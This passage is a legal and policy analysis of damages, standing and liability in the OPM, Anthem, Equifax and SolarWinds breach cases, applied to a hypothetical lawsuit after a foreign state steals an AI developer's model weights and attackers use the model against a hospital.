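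The drawback of a class like this is that each claimant has to prove a loss. More than 27,000 people filed claims, about one in 800 of those affected, and the administrator accepted fewer than a fifth of them. A claimant needed a receipt, bank statement, pay stub or similar record, and a sworn statement alone was not enough. Lost time counted only if it had cost the claimant money, for example by using up paid leave. Most of the claimants' expenses dated from 2015, but claims did not open until 2022, so many people had probably thrown their records away.

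The parties tried to make claiming easier. The administrator presumed that the OPM breach had caused any spending on credit monitoring or credit freezes between 22 April 2015 and 1 January 2016, as long as the claimant attested to it. It also had to give people a chance to fix incomplete claims. A lack of publicity was not the main problem. According to Nextgov's *A judge has finalized the $63M OPM hack settlement*, the administrator planned advertisements that would make more than 700 million impressions. The administrator emailed several million people directly as well.

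Free protection from the government probably reduced the number of claims too. Congress required OPM to provide ten years of credit monitoring and identity theft protection, under two contracts worth up to $756 million, twelve times the settlement fund. About 3.2 million people had signed up by March 2022. They had less reason to buy their own protection, so they were less likely to have a loss to claim for. Government Executive reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had called the level of coverage "likely unnecessary".

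The order binds only class members, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had told Jackson that people without a financial loss were outside the class and would release nothing. Government Executive therefore overstated the order's effect when it reported that nearly all 22 million people affected had given up the right to sue, apart from 114 who opted out. People without a financial loss had no claim against OPM to give up, but whether the order binds them might matter for state-law claims against Peraton. The defendants could have cancelled the deal if 75 or more people opted out, but they went ahead with it.

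### Why Equifax's $125 shrank

When the Equifax settlement became public in July 2019, news reports told people they could collect $125. That payment was for people who already had credit monitoring and did not want the monitoring the settlement offered. The parties had capped these payments at $31 million in total, enough to pay $125 to 248,000 people, or about one class member in 590. If more people claimed the money, each would receive proportionally less.

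More than a tenth of the class filed a claim of some kind, which Martin compared with about 1.7% in another recent breach case. If only a million of those people had chosen the cash, each would have received $31. *(Update) The Famous Equifax Class Action Settlement Pays Out $5-$40 Per Person*, a post on the personal finance blog Doctor of Credit, reports a range that includes this figure.

The $125 was never guaranteed, although people had some reason to think it was. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *Federal Court Upholds Settlement Requiring Equifax to Pay for Data Breach* (2021) that Equifax had to pay each claimant $125 and had failed to do so. Martin found the first short notice ambiguous because it told people they "may be eligible" for $125. The longer notice explained the cap, and the plaintiffs' lawyers later let people who had asked for cash switch to credit monitoring.

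Payments for lost time were similarly capped. Class members could claim $25 an hour for time spent protecting themselves, and needed no documents for the first ten hours. The parties set aside at most $31 million for the first round of these claims and $38 million overall. If claims exceeded the cap, payments would be reduced proportionally, according to the official settlement website, *Equifax Data Breach Settlement*.

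Little of what Equifax paid reached the class as cash. In November 2024, as the administrator sent out the last payments, Equifax (2024) put the total for lost time, out-of-pocket losses and cash alternatives at about $70 million. That is 48 cents for each person in the class, and less than the plaintiffs' lawyers received. Unlike the OPM fund, the Equifax fund could not return money to the defendant. Anything left after the first round of claims had to go towards larger benefits for the class, which is why claimants received a second payment in 2024.

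The main benefit of the Equifax settlement was credit monitoring. Each class member could get four years of monitoring at all three national credit bureaus, then six more years at Equifax alone. Equifax agreed to add up to $2 billion if all 147 million people signed up, which suggests that the four-year service cost it about $14 per person. Someone buying protection individually would pay far more. Kenneth Coonce, for example, spent $312 on it after the Anthem breach. The settlement's value to the class therefore depends on whether one counts what the monitoring cost Equifax or what its users would have paid for it.

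### Anthem's fund and the fight over fees

Anthem's class members had the same choice between monitoring and cash. One objector, Leona Boone, argued that it was unfair to give some people money and others only monitoring. Judge Koh answered that monitoring was worth little to someone who already had it. After the parties amended the settlement, she also reopened the claims process until July 2018.

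The larger dispute was over the lawyers' fees. Koh had chosen a team of four firms, but she found that 53 firms and 329 people had billed almost 79,000 hours, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Adopting in Part Special Master's Report and Recommendation* (2018). The lawyers asked for $37.95 million, a third of the fund and the most the settlement allowed. A retired judge she appointed to check the bills recommended $28.6 million, and she awarded $31.05 million.

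An objector had prompted that review. His lawyers calculated in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Anthem, Inc. Data Breach Litigation* that the original proposal would have given the class $52 million in monitoring and cash, about 66 cents a person, with $23 million going to the firms that administered it. Koh's award left the class $6.9 million more than its lawyers' request would have, or about 9 cents a person.

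### Regulators' penalties and the size of the companies

Government agencies also imposed penalties, and in the Equifax case they increased what consumers got. The plaintiffs' lawyers first agreed with Equifax on a $310 million fund. According to Martin, the fund grew by $70.5 million after negotiations with regulators. Equifax then settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico for at least $575 million.

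The $575 million and the $380.5 million overlap, because about $300 million of the regulators' total was the consumer fund itself, which the agencies accepted as compensation for the public. The rest was $175 million for the states and territories and $100 million for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The two states that had stayed out, Massachusetts and Indiana, settled in 2020 for about $18 million and $19.5 million. Britain's data protection regulator fined Equifax's British subsidiary £500,000 in 2018, the most the law then allowed, and the country's financial regulator fined it another £11 million or so in 2023.

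Anthem's penalties were much smaller. In October 2018 it paid $16 million to the Department of Health and Human Services, then the department's largest settlement under the health privacy law HIPAA and almost ten times Anthem's 2013 fine for an earlier breach. Two years later Anthem paid $39.5 million to a group of states and $8.7 million to California. The insurance commissioners had asked only for better security and credit protection. No regulator fined OPM.

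Anthem paid its customers and the government about $179 million in total, or 0.2% of its 2017 revenue of about $90 billion. Insurance may have covered some of this. The Today's General Counsel article *$115M Payout In Anthem Data Breach Settlement Gets Judge OK* (2018) reports that the company had $100 million of insurance against cyberattacks at the time of the breach, although the cost of responding to the hack may have used up part of it.

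Equifax paid about $693 million to consumers, lawyers and American authorities, roughly a fifth of its 2017 revenue of about $3.4 billion. Its shareholders' lawsuit brought the total to a quarter. Relative to its size, Equifax paid about a hundred times as much as Anthem, though its breach affected fewer than twice as many people. Fines and settlements tend to grow with the number of records and the seriousness of the failures, and much less with the company's revenue, so a payment that seriously hurts one company may barely affect another.

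Even for Equifax, the lawsuits were only part of the cost. By the spring of 2019 it had recorded about $1.4 billion in costs from the breach. Roughly half was money set aside for settlements and penalties, and most of the rest went to investigating the hack and rebuilding its systems. By January 2017, Anthem had committed $260 million to security and other measures, more than twice what it later paid to settle the class action.

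### What shareholders recovered from Equifax

A company's investors can also sue after a breach. Under federal securities law, they must show that the company misled them, for example by describing its security as strong when managers knew it was weak, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They don't have to show that anyone misused the stolen data, so they mostly avoid the problems breach victims have with standing and with proving that the data was used for fraud.

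Equifax's shares lost about a third of their value in the week after it announced the breach. Investors led by a German asset manager, Union, sued over the company's earlier statements about how well it protected data. In January 2019, Judge Thrash allowed the investors' claims over those statements to continue against Equifax and its former chief executive, Richard Smith, but dismissed the claims against three other executives. He let the consumers' negligence claim proceed on the same day.

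Equifax settled with the investors for $149 million in 2020, more than twice the $70 million in cash that reached consumers, although there were far fewer investors. The difference comes from how the law measures loss. An economist can calculate each investor's loss from the fall in the share price, but a stolen Social Security number usually causes no measurable loss unless someone uses it.

A separate derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors and executives on the company's behalf, settled for $32.5 million. Money from a derivative suit goes to the company, whereas a securities settlement takes money from the company, and so indirectly from its current owners, to compensate people who bought shares before the breach became known. Neither pays the people whose records the hackers took.

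### SolarWinds and the limits of suing over a state hack

The largest test of investor claims after a state hack involved SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes Orion, software organisations use to manage their computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an Orion update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers then broke into several federal agencies and companies. When this became public in December 2020, SolarWinds' shares fell by about a quarter in two days.

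Investors sued SolarWinds in Texas, arguing that it had exaggerated its security. Judge Robert Pitman let most of the case go forward in March 2022, and SolarWinds agreed that year to settle for $26 million, which its insurers were to pay. The involvement of Russian intelligence did not defeat the claims at that stage, because the investors were suing over what SolarWinds had told them, not its failure to stop the attack.

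Pension funds that owned SolarWinds shares brought a different claim in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, arguing that the directors had failed to oversee cybersecurity. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the case in September 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision the next year. Under Delaware law, directors are personally liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. Glasscock thought the plaintiffs had described a board that did its job badly, but not one that deliberately ignored its duties or let the company break the law.

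The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of fraud over a security statement on the company's website, the risks disclosed to investors and the announcements made after the hack. It also argued that poor cybersecurity broke a rule requiring companies to have adequate internal accounting controls. If that argument had succeeded, the SEC could have punished weak security without having to find a misleading statement.

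In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case. He held that accounting controls are about financial records, and that Congress had not given the SEC power over cybersecurity in general. He also found that the company had warned investors adequately and that its announcements after the attack, made when it still knew little, were not misleading. He kept only the fraud claims about the website statement. That statement had described strong passwords and strict access limits while employees were writing to one another about serious weaknesses in both.

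The SEC never had to prove those claims. The two sides told the judge in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but in November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the whole case, with no penalty. In October 2024, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, which all used Orion and were victims of the hack, had paid the SEC about $7 million in total to settle accusations that they had played down how badly the hackers had affected them.

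The securities claims that survived against Equifax and SolarWinds were about what the companies had said about their security. A company can reduce that risk by securing its systems or by making fewer promises about them. If it only makes fewer promises, investors know less about its security and the people whose data it holds are no safer. The threat of a securities suit therefore probably does more to make companies honest about their security than to make them improve it.

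### Did the lawsuits improve security?

Nobody has shown with good data that breach lawsuits make defendants more secure. The question is hard to study because outsiders cannot see how good a company's security is, and a count of later breaches misses undetected ones. Defendants have also just suffered bad breaches, so they would likely spend more on security even if nobody sued.

Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), examined federal lawsuits over breaches between 2000 and 2010. They found that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. The second result does not prove that monitoring prevents lawsuits, but a company reading it would conclude that it could lower its legal risk after a breach even if it had spent nothing on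 security beforehand.

There is better evidence for laws that require companies to tell people about breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. Part of the reduction may come from people protecting themselves once they know about a breach. The laws also make most lawsuits possible, since people cannot sue over a theft they never hear about, so the effect of disclosure is hard to separate from the effect of litigation.

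Lawsuits may also do some harm to security. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and security consultants, and found that companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a hack so that its findings stay confidential if someone sues. To protect that confidentiality, lawyers may tell investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a full report, and the company's own security staff may never see the results. The plaintiffs used Mandiant's findings against Anthem, which helps explain why a lawyer would give this advice.

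The three defendants' histories only partly show whether the payments changed their security, and the order of events is the most useful evidence. Before it settled, Equifax said it would spend an extra $1.25 billion on technology and security between 2018 and 2020. The July 2019 settlement required it to spend at least $1 billion on security over five years. The two sums do not cover exactly the same things, but the company had already planned to spend a similar amount over a shorter period. Equifax later put its spending on security and technology at more than $1.5 billion.

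Still, unlike Equifax's own plans, the settlement requires an independent assessor to check the company's compliance and lets Judge Thrash enforce the terms. Even under a new chief executive or in a bad year, Equifax could not lawfully have cut its security budget below the minimum. It is hard to judge from outside how much this mattered, because the assessor's reports are not routinely public, as the inspector general's audits of OPM are. Equifax also maintains that there is no evidence anyone has sold or used the stolen data. If that is true, the reason may be the hackers' motives more than anything the company did afterwards.

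Anthem followed the same order, committing the $260 million five months before it reached the class settlement. No published audit shows whether Anthem's security improved more than that of other large insurers, which all knew about the breach.

The clearest evidence is about OPM, because auditors publish reports on federal agencies. In August 2017 the GAO found that OPM had completed 11 of the 19 measures the government's computer emergency team had recommended after the breaches. In November 2018 it found that OPM had carried out 51 of the GAO's own 80 recommendations, which left more than a third outstanding three years after the breach became public. OPM made some of this progress after Judge Jackson dismissed the case and before the D.C. Circuit revived it.

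The settlement gave OPM little additional reason to improve. The plaintiffs dropped their request for a court order on security, and the fund cost the agency nothing, though OPM had to pay for notices and administration, starting with a deposit of $3.5 million. Pressure from Congress, the inspector general and the GAO probably mattered much more, as did the resignation of the agency's director, Katherine Archuleta, in July 2015.

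The lawsuits may have had an effect despite this sequence. People sued OPM, Anthem and Equifax within weeks of the announcements, so managers knew from the start that a court might examine their security and had reason to close known gaps. Other companies may also have learned from the size of the Equifax settlement, and an audit of Equifax would not show their reaction. A better test would compare companies in states whose courts recognise a duty to protect data, as Pennsylvania's did in 2018, with similar companies in states whose courts do not.

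## How would a lawsuit over stolen AI weights fare under these cases?

A lawsuit over stolen weights would probably go badly for the people the stolen model hurt most, and better for the company's own customers and investors. The OPM and Equifax rulings would help any plaintiff argue that the company should have expected the hack, and that the hacker's crime does not automatically excuse the company. They would help much less in showing that the company owed the plaintiff a duty of care, because every successful plaintiff in those cases had some connection to the stolen data. Courts have not yet had a case over weight theft, so this analysis argues by analogy.

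Suppose that outside assessors tell an AI developer in California that its security would stop criminals but not a foreign state. The company makes the cheap improvements and puts off the expensive ones. A foreign state then copies the weights of the company's best model and takes some customer accounts. A year later, attackers use a model built from those weights to shut down a hospital's computers for three weeks. The hospital cancels operations, sends ambulances elsewhere and loses $50 million.

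| Plaintiff | Standing in federal court | Duty | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Yes, probably | Unsettled | Very hard to prove | Large, mostly financial |
| A member of the public at greater risk | Probably not | Unsettled | No harm to trace yet | None yet |
| A customer whose records were stolen too | Depends on the court and the data | Fairly clear | Arguable, for the records only | Small for each person |
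| A shareholder | Yes | Set by securities law | Shown by the fall in the share price | Measurable |

### What the assessors' warning would prove

The assessors' warning is the closest parallel to the OPM case. It would help the hospital in the same way the inspector general's audits helped the federal employees, but only if the company owed the hospital a duty.

Real AI companies have received similar warnings. RAND defines five security levels for protecting weights, based on which attackers each level should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations. In the first half of 2026, the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* already put the leading developers at roughly SL3.

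The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report cited two unnamed people, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, and Reuters could not verify it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, has "below" in the summary but "at or below" in the text. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

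A jury would probably never see the newspaper article, because it is hearsay. But a complaint can rely on it, and the plaintiffs could then demand the reviews themselves. In court, Anthropic would probably repeat its objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which OPM could not say about its own inspector general.

Anthropic's own documents would be harder to dismiss, since a plaintiff can generally use a company's statements against it. Faisal reports that Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. The company described sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) as "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer does better.

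Juries consider what the rest of an industry does, but following industry practice is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned the crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the federal appeals court in New York still held these owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology.

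Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later reduced reasonable care to a formula. Skipping a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose better security would cost the AI company $200 million and cut the chance of theft by a state by 20 percentage points, and that a theft has a 5% chance of leading to $10 billion of damage. The precaution is worth 0.20 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $100 million, so skipping it is reasonable. If a theft instead has a 20% chance of leading to that damage, the precaution is worth $400 million and skipping it is careless. Nobody has good data on that chance, so the jury would hear competing experts' guesses.

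The formula shows why breach of duty would be harder to prove here than against Equifax. Equifax had failed to install a free patch, whereas security against states is expensive. According to Mehta, Rosen said that companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict what staff can see, all of which could slow their research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic put off pre-training a new base model, the first and longest stage of building one, for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against weight theft. A defence lawyer would present the delay as proof of care. A plaintiff's lawyer would say it proves that the company knew about the danger and could stop work to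 deal with it, and would ask why the delay wasn't longer.

The plaintiffs would have a simpler case if the state had got in by ordinary means, as the hackers did at OPM and Equifax. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The group did not take the model's weights, but its route resembles the stolen KeyPoint login. If a state copied weights that way, the plaintiffs could argue about one badly supervised account instead of the cost of SL4.

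### The injured people never entrusted the company with anything

Federal workers gave OPM their personal histories, and Anthem's members gave it their personal details and paid it premiums. The Equifax case is closest to the hospital's, because most people in Equifax's files had never dealt with the company, but those files were still about them. Weights, by contrast, are the developer's own property, like the database designs that the hackers took from Equifax, and theft law treats the developer as the victim.

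This matters most for duty, because none of the statutes, promises and relationships that supported a duty in the breach cases covers a hospital that had no dealings with the AI company. Judge Thrash's ruling for the banks comes closest, but even the banks had a connection to the stolen data.

The hospital would therefore do better to argue that the company had lost control of something dangerous. *United States v. Stevens* (2008) is a very close precedent. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax sent by post. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a research organisation, alleging that poor laboratory security had let someone take the bacteria. The Supreme Court of Florida held that a laboratory handling such material owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to keep it from being intercepted and released. The government settled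 in 2011 for $2.5 million.

The September 11 litigation also helps plaintiffs. In 2003 Alvin Hellerstein, a federal judge in New York, allowed people injured on the ground, and the families of those killed there, to sue the airlines and airport security companies over the screening that had let the hijackers through. These people had no relationship with the airlines. Hellerstein reasoned that a crash is one of the obvious dangers when hijackers take over a plane.

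An AI company would answer that a model is more like fertiliser than anthrax, because most people use it for harmless work. Courts have protected fertiliser makers. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the company whose ammonium nitrate they said was in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their case in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), holding that the bombers' crime was a supervening cause, meaning one that replaces the defendant's conduct as the legal cause of the harm. A year later another appeals court ruled the same way for the makers of fertiliser used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

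The judge's choice of analogy may depend on how the company has described its model. A company that has released its model only to vetted organisations and told the public that thieves could do enormous damage with it will struggle to compare the model to fertiliser. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company that says less about danger would have an easier defence, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to say less.

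California law would probably matter a lot, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. Its courts start from a general duty of care but make exceptions for policy reasons. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman alleged that her husband had caught COVID-19 at work through his employer's carelessness and infected her. The Supreme Court of California found that her infection was foreseeable but that the employer owed her no duty, because the possible claims had no sensible limit. A stolen model could harm almost anyone, so a developer would rely heavily on *Kuciemba*. A plaintiff would reply that the employer did not create the virus, whereas the developer built the model.

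Scholars who have considered the question see a stronger case for a duty of care than the breach cases suggest. The RAND primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) argues that AI developers already owe the ordinary duty of reasonable care without any new statute, and that this duty covers how they store their systems as well as how they release them. It also expects states to differ sharply over liability for harm done by third parties. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, began drafting principles of civil liability for AI, which may narrow those differences.

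### The hospital

The hospital would have little trouble establishing standing, because it has lost $50 million. It would have to trace that loss back through the attackers and the thief to the company, but the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar chain in the OPM case. The tracing test for standing is also looser than the test for liability.

Foreseeability, which is part of both duty and causation, might also favor the hospital. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attackers would soon threaten hospitals and water treatment plants, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Anthropic had also accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude Code tool to try to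 breach about 30 targets, allegedly succeeding with several. Judge Thrash relied on similar facts, including Equifax's own public statements about criminals' interest in its data. A company that signed such a letter could hardly argue that an attack on a hospital was unforeseeable, though it could still argue that nobody had ever carried one out with stolen weights.

The hospital would have the most trouble proving that the theft made a difference. Judges Koh and Thrash did not let companies get claims dismissed by pointing to other breaches, but at trial the hospital would have to show that the attack would probably have failed without the stolen model. If the attackers had a 60% chance of success with the model and a 40% chance without it, the chance that a successful attack depended on the model is (60 − 40) ÷ 60, or one in three, and the hospital loses. If they had only a 20% chance without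 it, the chance is two in three and the hospital wins. The hospital therefore wins only if the stolen model more than doubled the attackers' chance of success.

The hospital must then show that better security would have kept the weights safe. The assessors' warning would partly hurt its case here, because if the company's security could not stop a state, the company will question whether any security it could reasonably have bought would have. Suppose an expert says there is a 70% chance that reasonable security would have stopped the theft. Combined with the two-in-three figure, and assuming the two are independent, the chance that the company's carelessness caused the shutdown is about 47%, just under the 50% the hospital must exceed. Juries rarely reason so exactly, and some courts ask only whether the carelessness was a substantial factor. Still, the hospital could lose overall even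 with a good case at each step.

The year between the theft and the attack makes this worse. If rival models that anyone could download had caught up by then, the attackers may not have needed the stolen one. The hospital might also be unable to prove which model they used, because attackers running a model on their own computers leave the developer no record. The hospital would depend on investigators recovering a copy or on what an intelligence agency was willing to disclose. The OPM plaintiffs could at least match a false tax return to the Social Security numbers in the agency's files.

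If the hospital proved causation, it would still face the economic loss rule. The Supreme Court of California applied the rule strictly in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). After a leak at a gas storage site led thousands of residents to move out, local businesses could not recover their lost income because the gas had not damaged their property. The hospital has a stronger claim than those businesses because the attackers disabled its own machines, but courts disagree about whether an unusable computer or a corrupted file is property damage. The family of a patient who died after an ambulance had to travel further would not face this rule, but they would have to prove that the delay killed her.

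A jury would also divide the blame. Suppose it gave 60% to the attackers, 25% to the developer and 15% to the hospital, which had been slow to update its systems. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $12.5 million of the $50 million loss. California makes a defendant jointly responsible for all of a plaintiff's economic losses except the plaintiff's own share, so the developer could owe $42.5 million. The difference matters because nobody is likely to collect anything from the foreign state.

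A jury has previously put most of the blame for an attack on an organisation that ignored a warning. In the 1980s, security advisers told the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey that a car bomb could go off in the public garage under the World Trade Center, and recommended closing it. The Port Authority kept it open, and bombers set off a bomb there in 1993. In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority 68% at fault and the bombers 32%. New York's highest court threw out the claims in 2011, by one vote, because the agency had been performing a governmental function. A private AI company would not have that defence.

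If an attack were larger, the company might not be able to pay for the harm. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry may not "have sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan. To address this problem, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, where the company can afford to pay, at a level that reflects the disaster it risked. The hospital's case might qualify, but courts have not adopted the idea, and punitive damages normally require far worse conduct than carelessness.

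### A member of the public who faces a greater risk

A woman in another town who reads about the attack and fears that her own hospital will be next would have a weaker case than anyone in the OPM files. After *TransUnion*, a risk of harm does not by itself support a claim for damages in federal court. Her risk is also less personal, because the OPM thieves held a file on each plaintiff, while the thieves with the AI model hold nothing about her and she faces the same risk as everyone else. Federal courts call a complaint like this a generalised grievance and usually refuse to hear it.

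The harm she fears also depends on the decisions of strangers, who would have to keep using the model, choose her hospital and break into it while she needed treatment. That resembles the speculative chain of events the Supreme Court rejected in *Clapper*. The Fourth Circuit has held that even a 33% chance of harm is far too low, and her risk would be much smaller.

In one line of cases, courts have been more willing to find standing based on a small risk of grave harm. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit found that an environmental group had standing because its members each faced a lifetime risk of about one in 200,000 of non-fatal skin cancer from an ozone-depleting chemical. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to fall ill. However, it was challenging a government rule rather than seeking damages.

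She could also seek an injunction, but it would not help her much, because a judge could order the company to protect its next model but could not recover the stolen one. The Treasury employees' union had standing to seek better security at OPM because the agency still held the union members' files and the inspector general was still finding faults in its security. The woman would have to allege that a second theft was likely and that it would harm her in particular.

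A state court might be more open to a member of the public suing over stolen weights. In Georgia, the Athens Orthopedic Clinic patients' risk of identity theft counted as an injury, but they were suing over their own stolen records. No court in the breach cases has recognized a risk shared by the whole public as an injury.

### A customer whose records were taken too

The customer could use the breach precedents almost unchanged. An AI company holds customers' names, payment details and often long conversations. It may have promised in a privacy policy to protect them, as the Anthem insurers did, or it may owe a duty under *Dittman* because it collected them and stored them on a networked computer. The company would cite its terms of service in its defense. A clause excluding damages helped defeat the contract claims against Equifax, and terms of service may also send disputes to private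 arbitration.

If a chatbot user's account was stolen along with the weights, her standing to sue would depend on where she filed. A foreign government that wanted the weights might have taken the accounts only because they were on the same network, and would have little reason to publish or sell them. In the Fourth Circuit, that could defeat her claim. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so she could argue that a foreign official reading her conversations had intruded on her private life. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has recently accepted the disclosure of health information as enough for standing.

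Her damages would be modest, but the class could cost the company more than the hospital would. If California's breach statute applied, each Californian customer could recover between $107 and $799 without proving loss. For 100,000 of them, the total would be between $10.7 million and $79.9 million, compared with the hospital's $50 million. The law covers only certain kinds of unencrypted data, such as account numbers and medical information attached to a name, so the total would depend on what data the thieves found.

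All this money would be for the stolen records. The customer has no better claim than anyone else over the theft of the weights, because it did not make the service she paid for any worse. If the thieves had copied only the weights, the breach precedents would have given nobody a claim, although the danger to the public would be the same.

### A shareholder

Like the investors in Equifax and SolarWinds, the shareholder would sue over what the company had said about its security. The assessors' warning would be his best evidence if the company had received it and then called its weights well protected.

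Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October 2026, is an example of what a developer might tell investors. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists cyber threats among the filing's China-related warnings. A company must publish an S-1 before it sells shares to the public. Anyone who buys shares registered this way can sue if the document contained a material falsehood or left out something needed to make it accurate. The company is liable even if the mistake was innocent, so these claims are easier to prove than the fraud claims against Equifax.

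Candid warnings protect a company, as the judge in the SolarWinds case held when he found the company's risk disclosures adequate. But in cases against Google's parent Alphabet (2021) and Facebook (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as something that might happen when it already has. If the developer knew that a state had obtained its weights and told investors only that a theft could occur, the plaintiff would use that warning as its main evidence.

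Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh interests besides profit. Anthropic states on the cover of the filing that it must balance stockholders' financial interests with "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". The hospital could be among those affected, but under Delaware law only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

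A stockholder could instead accuse the directors of failing to oversee security. Delaware's courts rejected that claim against SolarWinds because its board, though badly run, had not acted in bad faith. A written warning from assessors would make the claim somewhat stronger in a case over stolen weights, since the directors would have known about a specific problem. Even so, deciding that SL4 costs too much is a business judgement, and Delaware judges seldom hold directors liable for one unless the company was breaking the law.

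### If the government had specified the security

KeyPoint lost its claim to the government's immunity because OPM had not told it to leave its login unprotected. An AI company with a government contract would lose the same claim if the contract required only "appropriate" security, or if it required SL4 and the company stayed at SL3. After *Hencely*, preemption would not protect the company either, because the government would not have ordered the security failure.

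The result could change if officials had approved the security arrangements in detail. *Boyle*, the helicopter case, sets three conditions for displacing state law over a product's design: the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. A developer would have to persuade a court to apply this test to a security plan. If the court agreed, a developer that had passed the assessors' warning to the government and been told to carry on would have a good defence, but one that had withheld the warning would lose that defence.

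The defence would also cover only what the government had specified. If the state stole a commercial model from servers that no official had reviewed, a defence contract for some other model would not protect the developer. Anthropic is unlikely to be able to rely on the defence for now. Nolan reports that President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the company is fighting a Pentagon decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

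Closer government involvement could also hurt the plaintiffs' case even if it gave the company no immunity. According to Mehta, Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments with AI companies. A developer that had read one would struggle to deny that it expected an attack, but the state secrets privilege could keep the assessment out of court.

### What California and New York require

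California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must explain how they protect unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer. They may not make materially false statements about how well they follow the framework. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers storing a model as well as developing and using it.

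The statute requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Under that part of the definition, the developer in the hypothetical could have said nothing for the whole year before the attack on the hospital. Data breach victims sue soon after they receive a notice, but the hospital would have had no notice and no reason to prepare.

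New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Neither law lets an injured person sue for a violation. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation, which protects insiders who report weak security. Their reports might provide evidence like the OPM inspector general's audits.

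The hospital would try to use SB 53 indirectly, by arguing that a company that broke its own published framework had failed to take reasonable care. The breach cases conflict on this point. Judge Thrash allowed a negligence claim based on a statute that only officials can enforce, while Judge Koh treated such a statute as a reason to reject one. SB 53 is also aimed at disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a judge could say that the legislature was not trying to prevent a $50 million loss. The framework would still be useful as evidence of what the company thought adequate.

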